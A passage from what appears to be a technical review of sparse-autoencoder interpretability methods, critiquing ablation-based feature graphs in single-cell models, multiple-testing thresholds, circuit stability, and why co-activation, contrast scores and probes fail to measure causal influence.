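Eight of the 20 largest hubs in the layer-5 graph have no annotation. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of bias in his earlier work, which started only from well-annotated features and so would have excluded these eight. However, 46% of all the features he traced have no annotation, so a random 20 would include about nine without one. The hubs are therefore no more likely to lack an annotation than other features, which agrees with his comparison of the top 20 and top 100 with the whole set.

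An unlabelled hub might represent biology that the databases don't cover, or something non-biological. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which also trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, found features for technical signals as well as biological ones. A feature that reflects how a cell was measured could plausibly affect thousands of others.

### "Inhibitory" edges

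Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory if ablating the source lowers the target. This reverses the usual meaning, in which removing an inhibitor should raise its target. Kendiukhov correctly interprets these edges as cases where the target depends on the source, but the label could mislead anyone who reads only the graph. His "inhibitory dominance" of 65–89% means that in most edges the source supports the target.

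He attributes the other edges, where ablation raises the target, to release from suppression. That may be true of some, but other targets may have entered the top 32 only because another feature dropped out. Comparing the features' scores before TopK would show how many of these edges arose that way.

### The connection from layer 0 to layer 17

One of Kendiukhov's main examples is a chain in Geneformer. Ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 lowers another in layer 5 (d = −3.84). Ablating the layer-5 feature lowers a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66), as does ablating the layer-0 feature (d = −2.30). He calls the edge from layer 0 to layer 17 a skip connection that bypasses layer 5.

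The edge from layer 0 to layer 17 is a total effect, so it doesn't show that any influence bypasses the layer-5 feature. Ablating the layer-0 feature would lower the layer-17 feature even if it acted only through the layer-5 feature. Ablating the layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its clean value would test for a bypass. If the layer-17 feature still fell, some of the influence would take another route. Comparing the three values of d can't replace this test, because each is divided by a different standard deviation.

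Other edges join features with the same label. Ablating a DNA-metabolism feature in layer 5 lowers DNA-metabolism features in layer 6 (−1.64) and layer 10 (−1.77), which Kendiukhov describes as reinforcement. In scGPT, 16 of the 50 top edges start from one proteasome feature and end at later proteasome features. (The proteasome is the cell's machinery for breaking down proteins.)

A simpler explanation is that the residual stream carries the source feature's vector forward, where a later SAE can detect it. The later SAE may represent that direction through several of its own features, whose activations would all fall when the vector is removed. This can't just be the same feature found again, because in Kendiukhov's atlas only 2–3% of Geneformer's features have a close match by direction in the next layer.

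### Labels and the order of the layers

The interpretation of the DNA-damage edges also depends on how the features are labeled. The longest-range example in one set runs from feature 3717 in layer 0 to a layer-6 feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the machinery that separates them, with a d of −3.47. Kendiukhov labels the source "DNA repair" and interprets the edge as DNA damage halting cell division. But Kendiukhov's atlas labels the same feature "cell cycle (G2/M)", and its top genes include CDK1 and CDC20, which drive cell division. Under that label, the edge connects two cell-division features and doesn't involve DNA damage.

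He also ranks biological processes by the average layer in which they appear in the graphs. Signalling processes such as the MAPK cascade (average layer 0.1) come first, and control of gene expression comes last, above layer 16. He interprets this as matching the order of events in a cell. But he recorded responses only in later layers, so layer 0 contains only sources, which he selected for their annotations. A process can average 0.1 only if nearly all its entries are these sources, so its position may reflect his selection as much as the model.

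### Shared annotations

To test whether the edges make biological sense, Kendiukhov counted how many join two features that share at least one database annotation. In the Geneformer graph with 120 sources, 31,176 edges joined two annotated features, and 16,507 of these (52.9%) had a shared annotation. He says this is far above chance but doesn't give the chance rate. That rate could be high, because he chose the sources for their many annotations. Some edges have more than 100 shared annotations, and a source with that many will often share at least one with an unrelated target.

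With SAEs trained on both kinds of cell, the share was 68.8% on leukaemia cells and 68.5% on healthy cells, although changing the input cells reduced the number of edges from 8,298 to 5,098. Kendiukhov concludes that biological coherence depends on the SAE and not on the cells. The labels belong to the SAE's features, so they stay the same when the cells change. If any two labelled features from these SAEs have an entry in common about 68% of the time, random pairs would give the same share as the edges. Drawing random targets for the same sources would show whether they do.

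The higher share with these SAEs is also hard to interpret. They existed for only four layers, so the 68.8% and the 52.9% come from different pairs of layers as well as different SAEs.

He did calculate a chance rate when he compared the two models. He treated each edge as a pair of labels and found 1,142 pairs in both Geneformer and scGPT, compared with 107 after he randomly shuffled the labels. But both models learned from measurements of which genes are active together in human cells, so both could easily link protein transport with the Golgi, for instance, without having learned how one affects the other.

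### The comparison with gene knockdowns

Kendiukhov also checked his edges against a published experiment on living K562 cells, which used CRISPRi, a technique that reduces the activity of a chosen gene, on 2,023 genes. He paired the top ten genes of each edge's source feature with the top ten of its target feature, giving up to 100 gene pairs per edge. Each pair had a prediction about whether the second gene's activity would rise or fall. He could compare 282,250 pairs with the experiment.

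The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of pairs. Predicted and real effect sizes were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.038. He also tested, for 599 source genes, whether the predicted targets included unusually many genes that responded to the knockdown. At the 5% significance level, 36 source genes passed, but about 30 would pass by chance.

Even 56.4% may not be better than chance. Kendiukhov compares it with 50%, which is the correct chance rate only if rises and falls are equally common in either the predictions or the experiment. Most of his edges predict falls. If 80% of predictions and 60% of real changes were falls, and the two were unrelated, they would agree in $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of cases. The 60% is hypothetical, as he doesn't report the real figure.

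He concludes that the models have learned which genes are active together, but not which genes control others. The edges may still accurately describe influence inside the models. The weak agreement could also come partly from translating the edges into gene pairs, since an effect between two features needn't apply to all 100 combinations of their genes.

Kendiukhov's atlas includes a test that avoids that translation. He ran Geneformer on cells in which CRISPRi had reduced the expression of one of 100 genes, and looked for changes in the features of layer 11. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. But of the 48 genes that encode transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, only three produced feature changes that matched the factor's known targets. With SAEs trained on both kinds of cell, the number rose to five.

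### Tracing features in a protein model

Researchers have also traced effects between features in ESM-2, a language model whose tokens are the amino acids of a protein. They studied how the model predicts which parts of a protein touch when it folds. By patching SAE features at individual positions, they found that a small set of features was necessary for this prediction. The set included early-layer features for short sequence motifs. Deeper-layer features for whole protein domains (larger units of a protein's structure) depended on the motif features.

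Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) built ProtoMech, a replacement model for tracing circuits in ESM-2, and used it to recover known biological motifs. Unlike Kendiukhov's ablations, a replacement model can separate direct effects from total ones.

A graph that starts from a prediction can miss some influences between features, as the circuit for Pythia-70M's succession feature did. But each feature in such a graph has a measured effect on something the model predicts. Biologists can also compare a predicted contact with the protein's known structure.

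## Sampling error, thresholds and comparison with chance

A graph includes an edge between two features when the effect size passes a threshold. Kendiukhov used a threshold of $|d|$ = 0.5 both for graphs based on 200 cells and for his exhaustive map of layer 5, which was based on 20. This threshold removes nearly all chance results with 200 cells but lets many through with 20.

### What a threshold of 0.5 excludes

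The paired t-test estimates how surprising a mean change would be if the average change over all possible inputs were zero. Its test statistic is $t = d_z\sqrt{n}$, so a $d_z$ of 0.5 gives a t of 7.1 with 200 inputs and 2.2 with 20. If the true average were zero, about 4% of samples of 20 inputs would give a t at least that far from zero in either direction (a two-sided p-value of 0.04). The standard error of $d_z$, which is how much it typically varies from sample to sample, is approximately

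$$\text{SE}(d_z) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{d_z^2}{2n}}$$

The table assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution.

| | 20 inputs | 200 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t at $d_z = 0.5$ | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Chance of passing if the true $d_z$ is 0 | 3.8% | less than one in a billion |
| Chance of passing if the true $d_z$ is 0.3 | about 20% | less than 1% |
| Chance of passing if the true $d_z$ is 0.8 | about 90% | nearly 100% |
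| Approximate 95% interval around a measured 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The network has no measurement noise, so the only uncertainty is whether the average change would have the same sign and a similar size in a new sample of cells.

### Chance edges among 56 million pairs

Kendiukhov kept about 1.4 million edges in the exhaustive map, or 2.5% of the roughly 56 million pairs. He calls these edges significant but doesn't describe any correction for the number of tests. If every true average were zero, 3.8% of the pairs, or 2.1 million, would still have a $|d_z|$ above 0.5. The map also required a consistency above 0.7, so at least 15 of the 20 cells had to change in the same direction. By a rough calculation, about half of the 2.1 million would meet that condition too, so chance alone could produce about a million edges.

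The real number of chance edges is probably much lower, because SAE features are inactive on most inputs, and a target that is zero in both runs in every cell can't pass the threshold. If only a quarter of the pairs changed in enough cells to be able to pass, we would expect about 250,000 chance edges, or 18% of the total. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many pairs changed at all.

His results give two indirect reasons to think that many edges are real. First, there were 694,646 edges into layer 6 but only 255,823 into layer 17. If chance produced about the same number in each layer, it could explain at most about 255,823 of the edges into layer 6. Second, the 30 layer-5 features that he traced with 200 cells had about as many edges into layer 6 as the average feature in the exhaustive map. Chance edges are practically absent with 200 cells, so if those 30 are typical, few of the map's edges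 into layer 6 are due to chance. But he chose the 30 for their biological annotations, and they may have more real edges than average.

The tests also depend on each other. Kendiukhov used the same saved clean runs for every source, so one unusual cell could affect thousands of pairs. Where responses are roughly linear, all of a source's targets have about the same $|d_z|$, so they pass or fail together. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of chance edges, but the actual number could be far above or below it.

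An experimenter can estimate the number of chance edges directly by flipping signs. She reverses the sign of every change in a random half or so of the cells, counts how many pairs pass the thresholds, and repeats this many times. Flipping whole cells preserves the dependence between pairs, and targets that never change stay at zero. She would need to store the individual changes instead of running totals, which takes about 4.5 gigabytes for 56 million pairs and 20 cells.

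### Why selected effects are too large

Pairs pass a threshold partly because of their true effects and partly by luck. Suppose many pairs have a true $d_z$ of 0.3, and an experimenter measures each on 20 inputs. About a fifth of them will pass a threshold of 0.5, and the measured values of those that pass will average a little over 0.6, about twice the true value.

$d_z$ can be too high by chance. The sampled inputs may have unusually large changes, which makes the mean too large, or unusually similar changes, which makes the standard deviation too small. The overestimate is usually worst for the highest values in a graph, which papers tend to discuss as examples.

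Using more inputs reduces the problem, and so does remeasuring the selected effects on inputs not used to select them. Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured all their intervention effects on 1,755 others. If the experimenter in the example remeasured her selected pairs on new inputs, their effects would average about 0.3 again. She could also split 200 cells in half, choose edges with one half and report effect sizes from the other. This needs no extra runs of the network, but each half gives less precise estimates than the full set.

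### Limiting the share of false edges

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* makes the general point that causal interventions on thousands of features (2025) don't by themselves deal with multiple testing. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those kept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

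$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate. It then keeps the $k$ results with the smallest p-values.

For the exhaustive map to keep 2.5% of its pairs at a rate of 5%, each kept pair would need a p-value of at most $0.025 \times 0.05$, or about 0.0012. With 20 cells, that requires a $|d_z|$ of about 0.85. Discarding the pairs that never change would relax this requirement, as long as the experimenter chooses them without looking at the direction or consistency of the effects.

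The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses a version that allows any dependence. For each feature, Khera's method keeps a running score of the evidence that ablation has an effect. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis of no effect before each new input. If that hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues.

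An experimenter can therefore check the score after every input and stop whenever she likes. With an ordinary t-test, repeated checking increases the chance of a false positive. Stopping early is useful in ablation because each new input requires another run of the network.

To correct for testing many features, the method keeps the $k$ highest scores if the lowest of them is at least $m/(kq)$, where $m$ is the number of features tested and $q$ is the target false discovery rate. Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Six features passed with $q = 0.05$, so each had a score of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05)$, or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false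 discoveries in ten repetitions, but it was less likely to find features with small effects.

Khera also tried knockoffs, the method in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, on the same GPT-2 data. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same statistical relations to the other features as the original but no connection to the outcome, and the original feature passes if it clearly outperforms its copy. No feature passed, but this isn't evidence that the six were false, because low statistical power can produce the same result.

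### Comparing a feature with similar features

To test whether an effect is specific to the source, the experimenter needs control ablations, preferably of features that are active about as often as the source and whose removal changes the activation by about as much. A correction for multiple testing can't establish this specificity. If subtracting any vector of similar length would lower the target, more inputs will only make that effect more statistically certain.

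Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used such controls to test features tied to a single word. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that word (its score before conversion to a probability). The controls were random features from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. For each layer, they tested whether ablating the single-word features lowered their words' logits more than ablating the controls did. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 208 layers, the difference was significant in 178 of them.

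Each of those tests covered a whole layer, so a significant result doesn't mean that every feature in the layer had an effect. Ablating a feature for a content noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. For number features, the average drop was 0.522, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1.

Matching the controls for activation left another possible explanation for the effect. Cho and colleagues had selected the features because their directions resembled the model's embedding of one word, and removing any direction close to a word's embedding might lower that word's logit. They therefore repeated the comparison with controls whose directions were equally close to an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of nine combinations of layer and SAE.

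Random active features are a weaker control. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that cause two Gemma 3 models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They selected 55 features that predicted errors or uncertainty and didn't merely reflect the format of the question. For comparison, they drew five random active features in each test setting. They ablated and steered each feature in both groups on the test questions where it was most active, using up to ten questions per feature.

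Intervening on the selected features at the words of the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than intervening on random features did. It also corrected more wrong answers. But the answer rarely changed, and the same feature could help or hurt depending on the prompt's wording and the order of the options.

The selected features' larger shifts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose the features partly by multiplying each one's activation by how well its direction matched the difference between the two answers. A feature with a high product is likely to move that difference more than a random one. The random features also weren't matched for the size of the edit. The rate of corrected answers is a better test because a large shift can go in either direction. On that measure,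 the selected features helped only occasionally.

Kendiukhov's exhaustive map has no separate control ablations, but its existing data could provide controls because each target has results from 4,065 sources. He could compare a source's effect on a target with the effects of similarly active sources on the same target, and keep the edge only if that effect was unusual among them. This comparison would be most useful with raw mean changes instead of $d_z$.

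### Circuits that change with the sample

The list of edges can be unstable even if every average is fairly accurate, because a small change in the averages moves pairs near the threshold across it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied this instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for connections between the attention heads and MLPs of language models. They measured each connection's effect on the model's output, not on an SAE feature.

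Méloux and colleagues first calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 Small, one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the same effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is $1/|d_z|$, so the exact effects often had a $|d_z|$ of about 2 and the estimates often had one below 1. They describe the exact effects as highly variable, but a researcher who applied Cohen's labels to $d_z$ would call the same effects very large and include them in a graph.

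If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 inputs is 5% of the mean, so this much variation doesn't make the average unreliable. The noisier estimates from attribution patching and the selection step probably contribute more to the instability of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues measured that instability with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original inputs with replacement, so some inputs appeared several times and others not at all, and rebuilt the circuit from each dataset. They then compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each share about 14.

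Circuits from newly generated datasets had a higher average overlap, 0.790. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original dataset's distinct inputs, so it has less information than a new dataset of the same size. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change with fresh data.

The choice of method could change a circuit even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about which year comes later, two ways of patching and combining the scores gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36, if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

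Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. For a feature graph, the share of samples in which each edge appears would be even more useful, because readers could see which edges to trust. An experimenter who has saved the individual changes can calculate this share without rerunning the network.

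In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) select components that stay in the circuit when the inputs vary. They delete each input with a fixed probability, find a circuit with the remaining inputs, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in nearly all of these circuits. If the results are too mixed to include or exclude it with confidence, they abstain and leave it out.

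They prove that the decisions to include or exclude a component stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ inputs in the original dataset, with

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion, $\tau$ is the required level of agreement, and the brackets mean rounding down. Their standard setting for image models is $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. A guarantee for five changes at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 89% of the inputs each time, so it needs a large dataset. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because it relies on a finite number of random deletions.

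On three tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had 38–75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and performed just as well. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they recognised the target class in 95% of images, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits about twice their size. Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable components were often harmful as well as unnecessary.

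The same procedure would work for a feature graph, using the thresholds on $d$ and consistency to find edges. But robustness to changing one or a few inputs is much weaker than evidence that an edge would appear in a completely new sample. All the smaller datasets come from the original one, so they share any bias it has. An edge produced by an artefact of the ablation would also pass if the artefact occurs on every input.

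### Effects that differ between contexts

Some of the variation in effect between inputs comes from what the source feature does. For example, a feature that helps a model copy words from earlier in a prompt may support a different word in every prompt. Its average effect on any particular word across prompts can then be close to zero, even if the model depends on the feature in every prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether features in Gemma-2-2B have the same effect in every context. They ablated a layer-12 feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded the change in the logits of all possible next words, which gave one vector per context. If the feature had the same effect everywhere, the vectors would point in about the same direction, though their lengths could differ. Such features were rare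 in all three types of SAE they tried.

They distinguished features for stored facts, such as which country a city is in, from features for operations on the prompt. In one of their tasks, the prompt defines rules, for example that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and that "names" and "drop" together mean "our". A feature that helps apply these rules might support "find" in one prompt and "our" in another. The effects of such features were mostly too scattered for a small set of directions to describe. The effects of features for facts more often fell within a few directions, but seldom within one.

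The evidence is stronger for facts than for operations. Hoang and colleagues had more than a thousand fact features in each SAE with enough contexts to analyse, but they selected only 4 to 78 features for each of the three tasks that relied on the prompt alone. They also measured effects on output words, so their results don't directly show how often a source's effects on later features vary in this way.

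If a feature's targets vary with context, a graph based on $d$ could miss some of the most widely used features. Suppose a source feature strongly supports a different one of 100 targets in each context, so each target responds in 1% of contexts. Every target then has a $|d_z|$ of about 0.10, and a threshold of 0.5 would leave the source without any edges. A feature that causes a tiny drop in all 100 targets, uniform across contexts, would have 100 edges.

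An experimenter can look for such cases by calculating effects separately for groups of similar inputs, such as prompts or cells of one type, but each group needs enough inputs. Kendiukhov's 200 healthy cells covered 88 cell types, an average of just over two cells per type, which is too few to show whether an edge holds in all types or only in some.

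## Why co-activation and contrast scores do not measure influence

Ablating thousands of features on hundreds of inputs takes a lot of computing time, whereas co-activation and contrast scores need only clean runs. Co-activation scores show which features tend to be active together, and contrast scores show which are more active on one kind of text than on another. Both measure association, because the researcher observes activations without changing any. Two features can be strongly associated without either influencing the other, and one can influence another without any positive association between them.

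### Features that are active together

A common measure of co-activation is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two features are active together with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which both $i$ and $j$ are active. A score of zero means the two features are active together as often as independent features would be, and each additional unit doubles the ratio.

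Suppose that in 1,000 sentences, a plural-noun feature is active in 200, a later linking-verb feature in 250, and both in 150. If the two were independent, we would expect both to be active in 50 sentences, so their PMI is $\log_2(150/50) = \log_2 3$, or about 1.6. Now suppose a third feature detects words ending in "-s" and is active in the same 200 sentences as the plural-noun feature. Its PMI with the linking-verb feature is therefore the same. But if the network uses only the plural-noun feature to compute the linking-verb feature, ablating the "-s" feature has no effect on the linking-verb feature.

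PMI also misses some real influences. Features for known people suppress a model's features for declining to answer, so their PMI is strongly negative even though one influences the other. When co-activation is counted by token position, PMI can also miss influence that passes through attention. A source feature at "keys" can influence a target feature at "were" even if the two are never active at the same position.

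### The overlap between co-activation and ablation targets

Kendiukhov compared ablation with co-activation in Geneformer. He checked how many of the features that responded to his ablations were also targets in the co-activation graph he had already built from PMI. The overlap was 91–95%, and he concluded that it "validates both methods".

Almost every feature in a layer is a target in the co-activation graph. If 4,101 of a layer's 4,608 features are targets, then on average 89.0% (4,101/4,608) of a random selection of features would be targets too.

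| Source and target layers | Co-activation targets | Ablation targets | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 5 | 4,101 | 1,113 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 4,369 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 4,205 | 881 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Across the three pairs of layers, the reported overlap exceeds chance by only about 20 of the 2,990 ablation targets. Even this excess may not come from influence, because a feature that is almost never active is unlikely to be a target in either graph.

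The comparison also uses different source features for each graph. Kendiukhov chose the sources for ablation by the quality of their annotations and the sources for the co-activation graph by how often they were active with other features. The two sets have no feature in common, so the graphs share no edges. A better test would check whether, within the same set of source-target pairs, those with a high PMI have larger ablation effects. His exhaustive map of layer 5 should make this possible for layers 5 and 11.

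### One symbol for contrasts and for effects

A contrast score measures how much more active a feature is on one kind of text than on another, for example on worked solutions to maths problems than on ordinary web pages. Researchers often report it as the version of Cohen's d for two separate groups. Ablation studies also use d, but to compare results on the same texts with and without an intervention. A contrast score involves no intervention, so a feature can have a contrast d of 1.0 without affecting anything later in the network.

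In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used contrast d to find candidate "reasoning features" and then tried to prove the label wrong. They compared each of two collections of step-by-step reasoning text with web text, in 64-token chunks. For every SAE feature, they recorded the highest activation in each chunk, calculated d between the two kinds of text, and kept the 100 features with the highest values. The average d of those 100 ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, which is medium to large by Cohen's conventions.

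But texts that contain reasoning also contain words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma and colleagues tested whether such words were enough to activate the candidate features. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into web text, and scored the increase in activation, again with Cohen's d. This second d does measure the effect of an intervention, but the intervention changes the text, and the effect is on the feature's own activation.

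Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the main combinations responded to the inserted words. In two smaller or older Gemma 2 model settings, 43% did. Some of the weak responses may be due to chance, because these counts include effects as small as 0.2 and each feature was categorized by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. Counting only effects of at least 0.5 lowers the range for the main combinations to 29–75%.

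For the candidates that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. In up to ten rounds per feature, it guessed what the feature detects, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text so that the meaning stayed but the activation disappeared. They tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

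This is a demanding test. A feature had to hold up under repeated attempts to find exceptions, and the same model wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that one feature might respond both to a phrase and to some aspect of reasoning. Their results still show that a feature can have a high contrast d and mostly detect wording.

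They also suggest why SAEs might favour such features. In their simplified model, an activation consists of a cue along one direction, such as the word "wait", and a reasoning component spread over many directions. The SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the cue has a coefficient of 5, the reasoning component has a typical coefficient of 1 in each of 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 2. The cue's coefficient falls to 3. Only about 5% of the reasoning coefficients are larger than 2, and after the subtraction they retain about 1% of the reasoning component's squared length. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning component, although the reasoning component was originally twice as long as the cue.

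In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues added three of the top candidates, one at a time, at twice their maximum activation. None improved accuracy on difficult maths or science questions. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one was large. Adding that feature reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, so its direction can clearly affect the output. The contrast score didn't indicate whether the effect would be helpful, and such a large edit may have disrupted the model.

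### Features that a probe reads

Researchers fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to predict something such as whether a statement is true. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains this information, but not that the network uses the features the probe relies on.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and measured its preference for "True" over "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 SAE features at that layer by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, then by how sensitive the model's preference was to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12 members. Two random rankings would share fewer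 than one on average, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also measured how much the probe's reading changed relative to its original size.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
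| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's reading about three times as much as ablating the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed, because ablating the features closest to the probe removed more of the activation's length: 13.9% on average, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

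The features with the highest sensitivity also did poorly. One likely reason is that the ranking used the gradient without multiplying it by the feature's activation, so it could favour inactive features. The ranking also ignored the sign of each gradient, so the effects of features in the same set could cancel.

Tiwari and colleagues selected the most effective set by fitting weights that reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible. This method accounts for each feature's activity as well as its direction. Its success makes sense because the probe's direction affected the model's answers. Removing that whole direction changed 18.1% of them, about as many as ablating the 16 features. A probe can therefore help find influential features, at least if its direction affects the model's answers.

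In a test on 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was the right answer, so calling these features "influential" doesn't mean that they make the model lie. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

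### What observed activations leave undetermined

More data can't always reveal how much one feature influences another. Suppose two entries of an activation, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every natural input. Then three networks that output $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ have the same output on every natural input. If both entries are 3, for example, all three networks output 3. But setting $x_1$ to zero on that input changes the first network's output by −3, the second's by 0 and the third's by −6. No correlation, contrast score or probe can distinguish these networks, because they depend only on data that the three networks share.

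Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit moves the activation in a direction that isn't a combination of the differences between natural activations, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that the researcher knows nothing else about how the network computes its output. Anyone who has the network can get the missing information by calculating a gradient or carrying out the ablation.

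In their experiments, steering edits met this condition almost completely. For prompts grouped by task, answer and length, about 99.9% of the length of a typical edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts of a group differed. This is partly because the groups were small. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of entries at each position. With many more prompts per group, less of the edit might lie outside those directions.

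They also analyse how far a probe's prediction can be from an intervention's effect. Their probe is a regression of the output on a feature's score at the last token position. If the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the score, the probe predicts that lowering the score by 2 will lower the output by 1. Writing $\rho$ for the probe's prediction and $\alpha$ for the gradient estimate of the effect, they show that

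$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Guo and colleagues illustrate each term with a small example in which the other two are zero. The last column below adds the average change in output from making the edit.

| Term | Natural values | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s = -2$ | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c = 1$ | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
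| $e = -0.5$ | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual, $s$, comes from curvature. A straight line from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ has a slope of 1, but the curve $x^3$ has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when the probe's score varies with something the edit does not change. In the example, the probe reads $x_1$ and predicts the output well, but only because $x_1$ always equals $x_2$.

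The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. Ablation removes 2 from $x$ where the slope is 1, and nothing where the slope is 0. The average edit (−1) times the average slope (0.5) is −0.5, but the average of the products is −1. Steering applies the same edit to every input, so $e$ is zero.

In the last example, the probe's prediction is exactly right and the gradient estimate is twice the actual effect. The formula compares the probe with a first-order estimate, which can itself be wrong for a large edit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gradient does better in real models.

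Guo and colleagues tested features of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, while the probe predicted it in 17–35%.

The probe predicted the direction of an effect correctly in only 17–35% of cases, less often than a coin toss would. The other 65–83% were not necessarily predictions in the wrong direction, because Guo and colleagues also counted a prediction of zero as a mistake. The probe reads only the last position and predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive there, which explains part of its failure. Probes that averaged a feature's score over positions mostly avoided this problem, but overall they still predicted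 effects that were too large.

For small steering steps, the gradient estimate of the effect is almost exact. It was typically only about 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient, so the coefficient overstated the effect more than twentyfold.

The experiments measured effects on an answer, not on later features, but the argument about the three networks holds for any output. If the output is a target feature's score, observed activations still can't distinguish a source feature that influences the target from one that is merely active at the same time.

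### Using association to choose what to ablate

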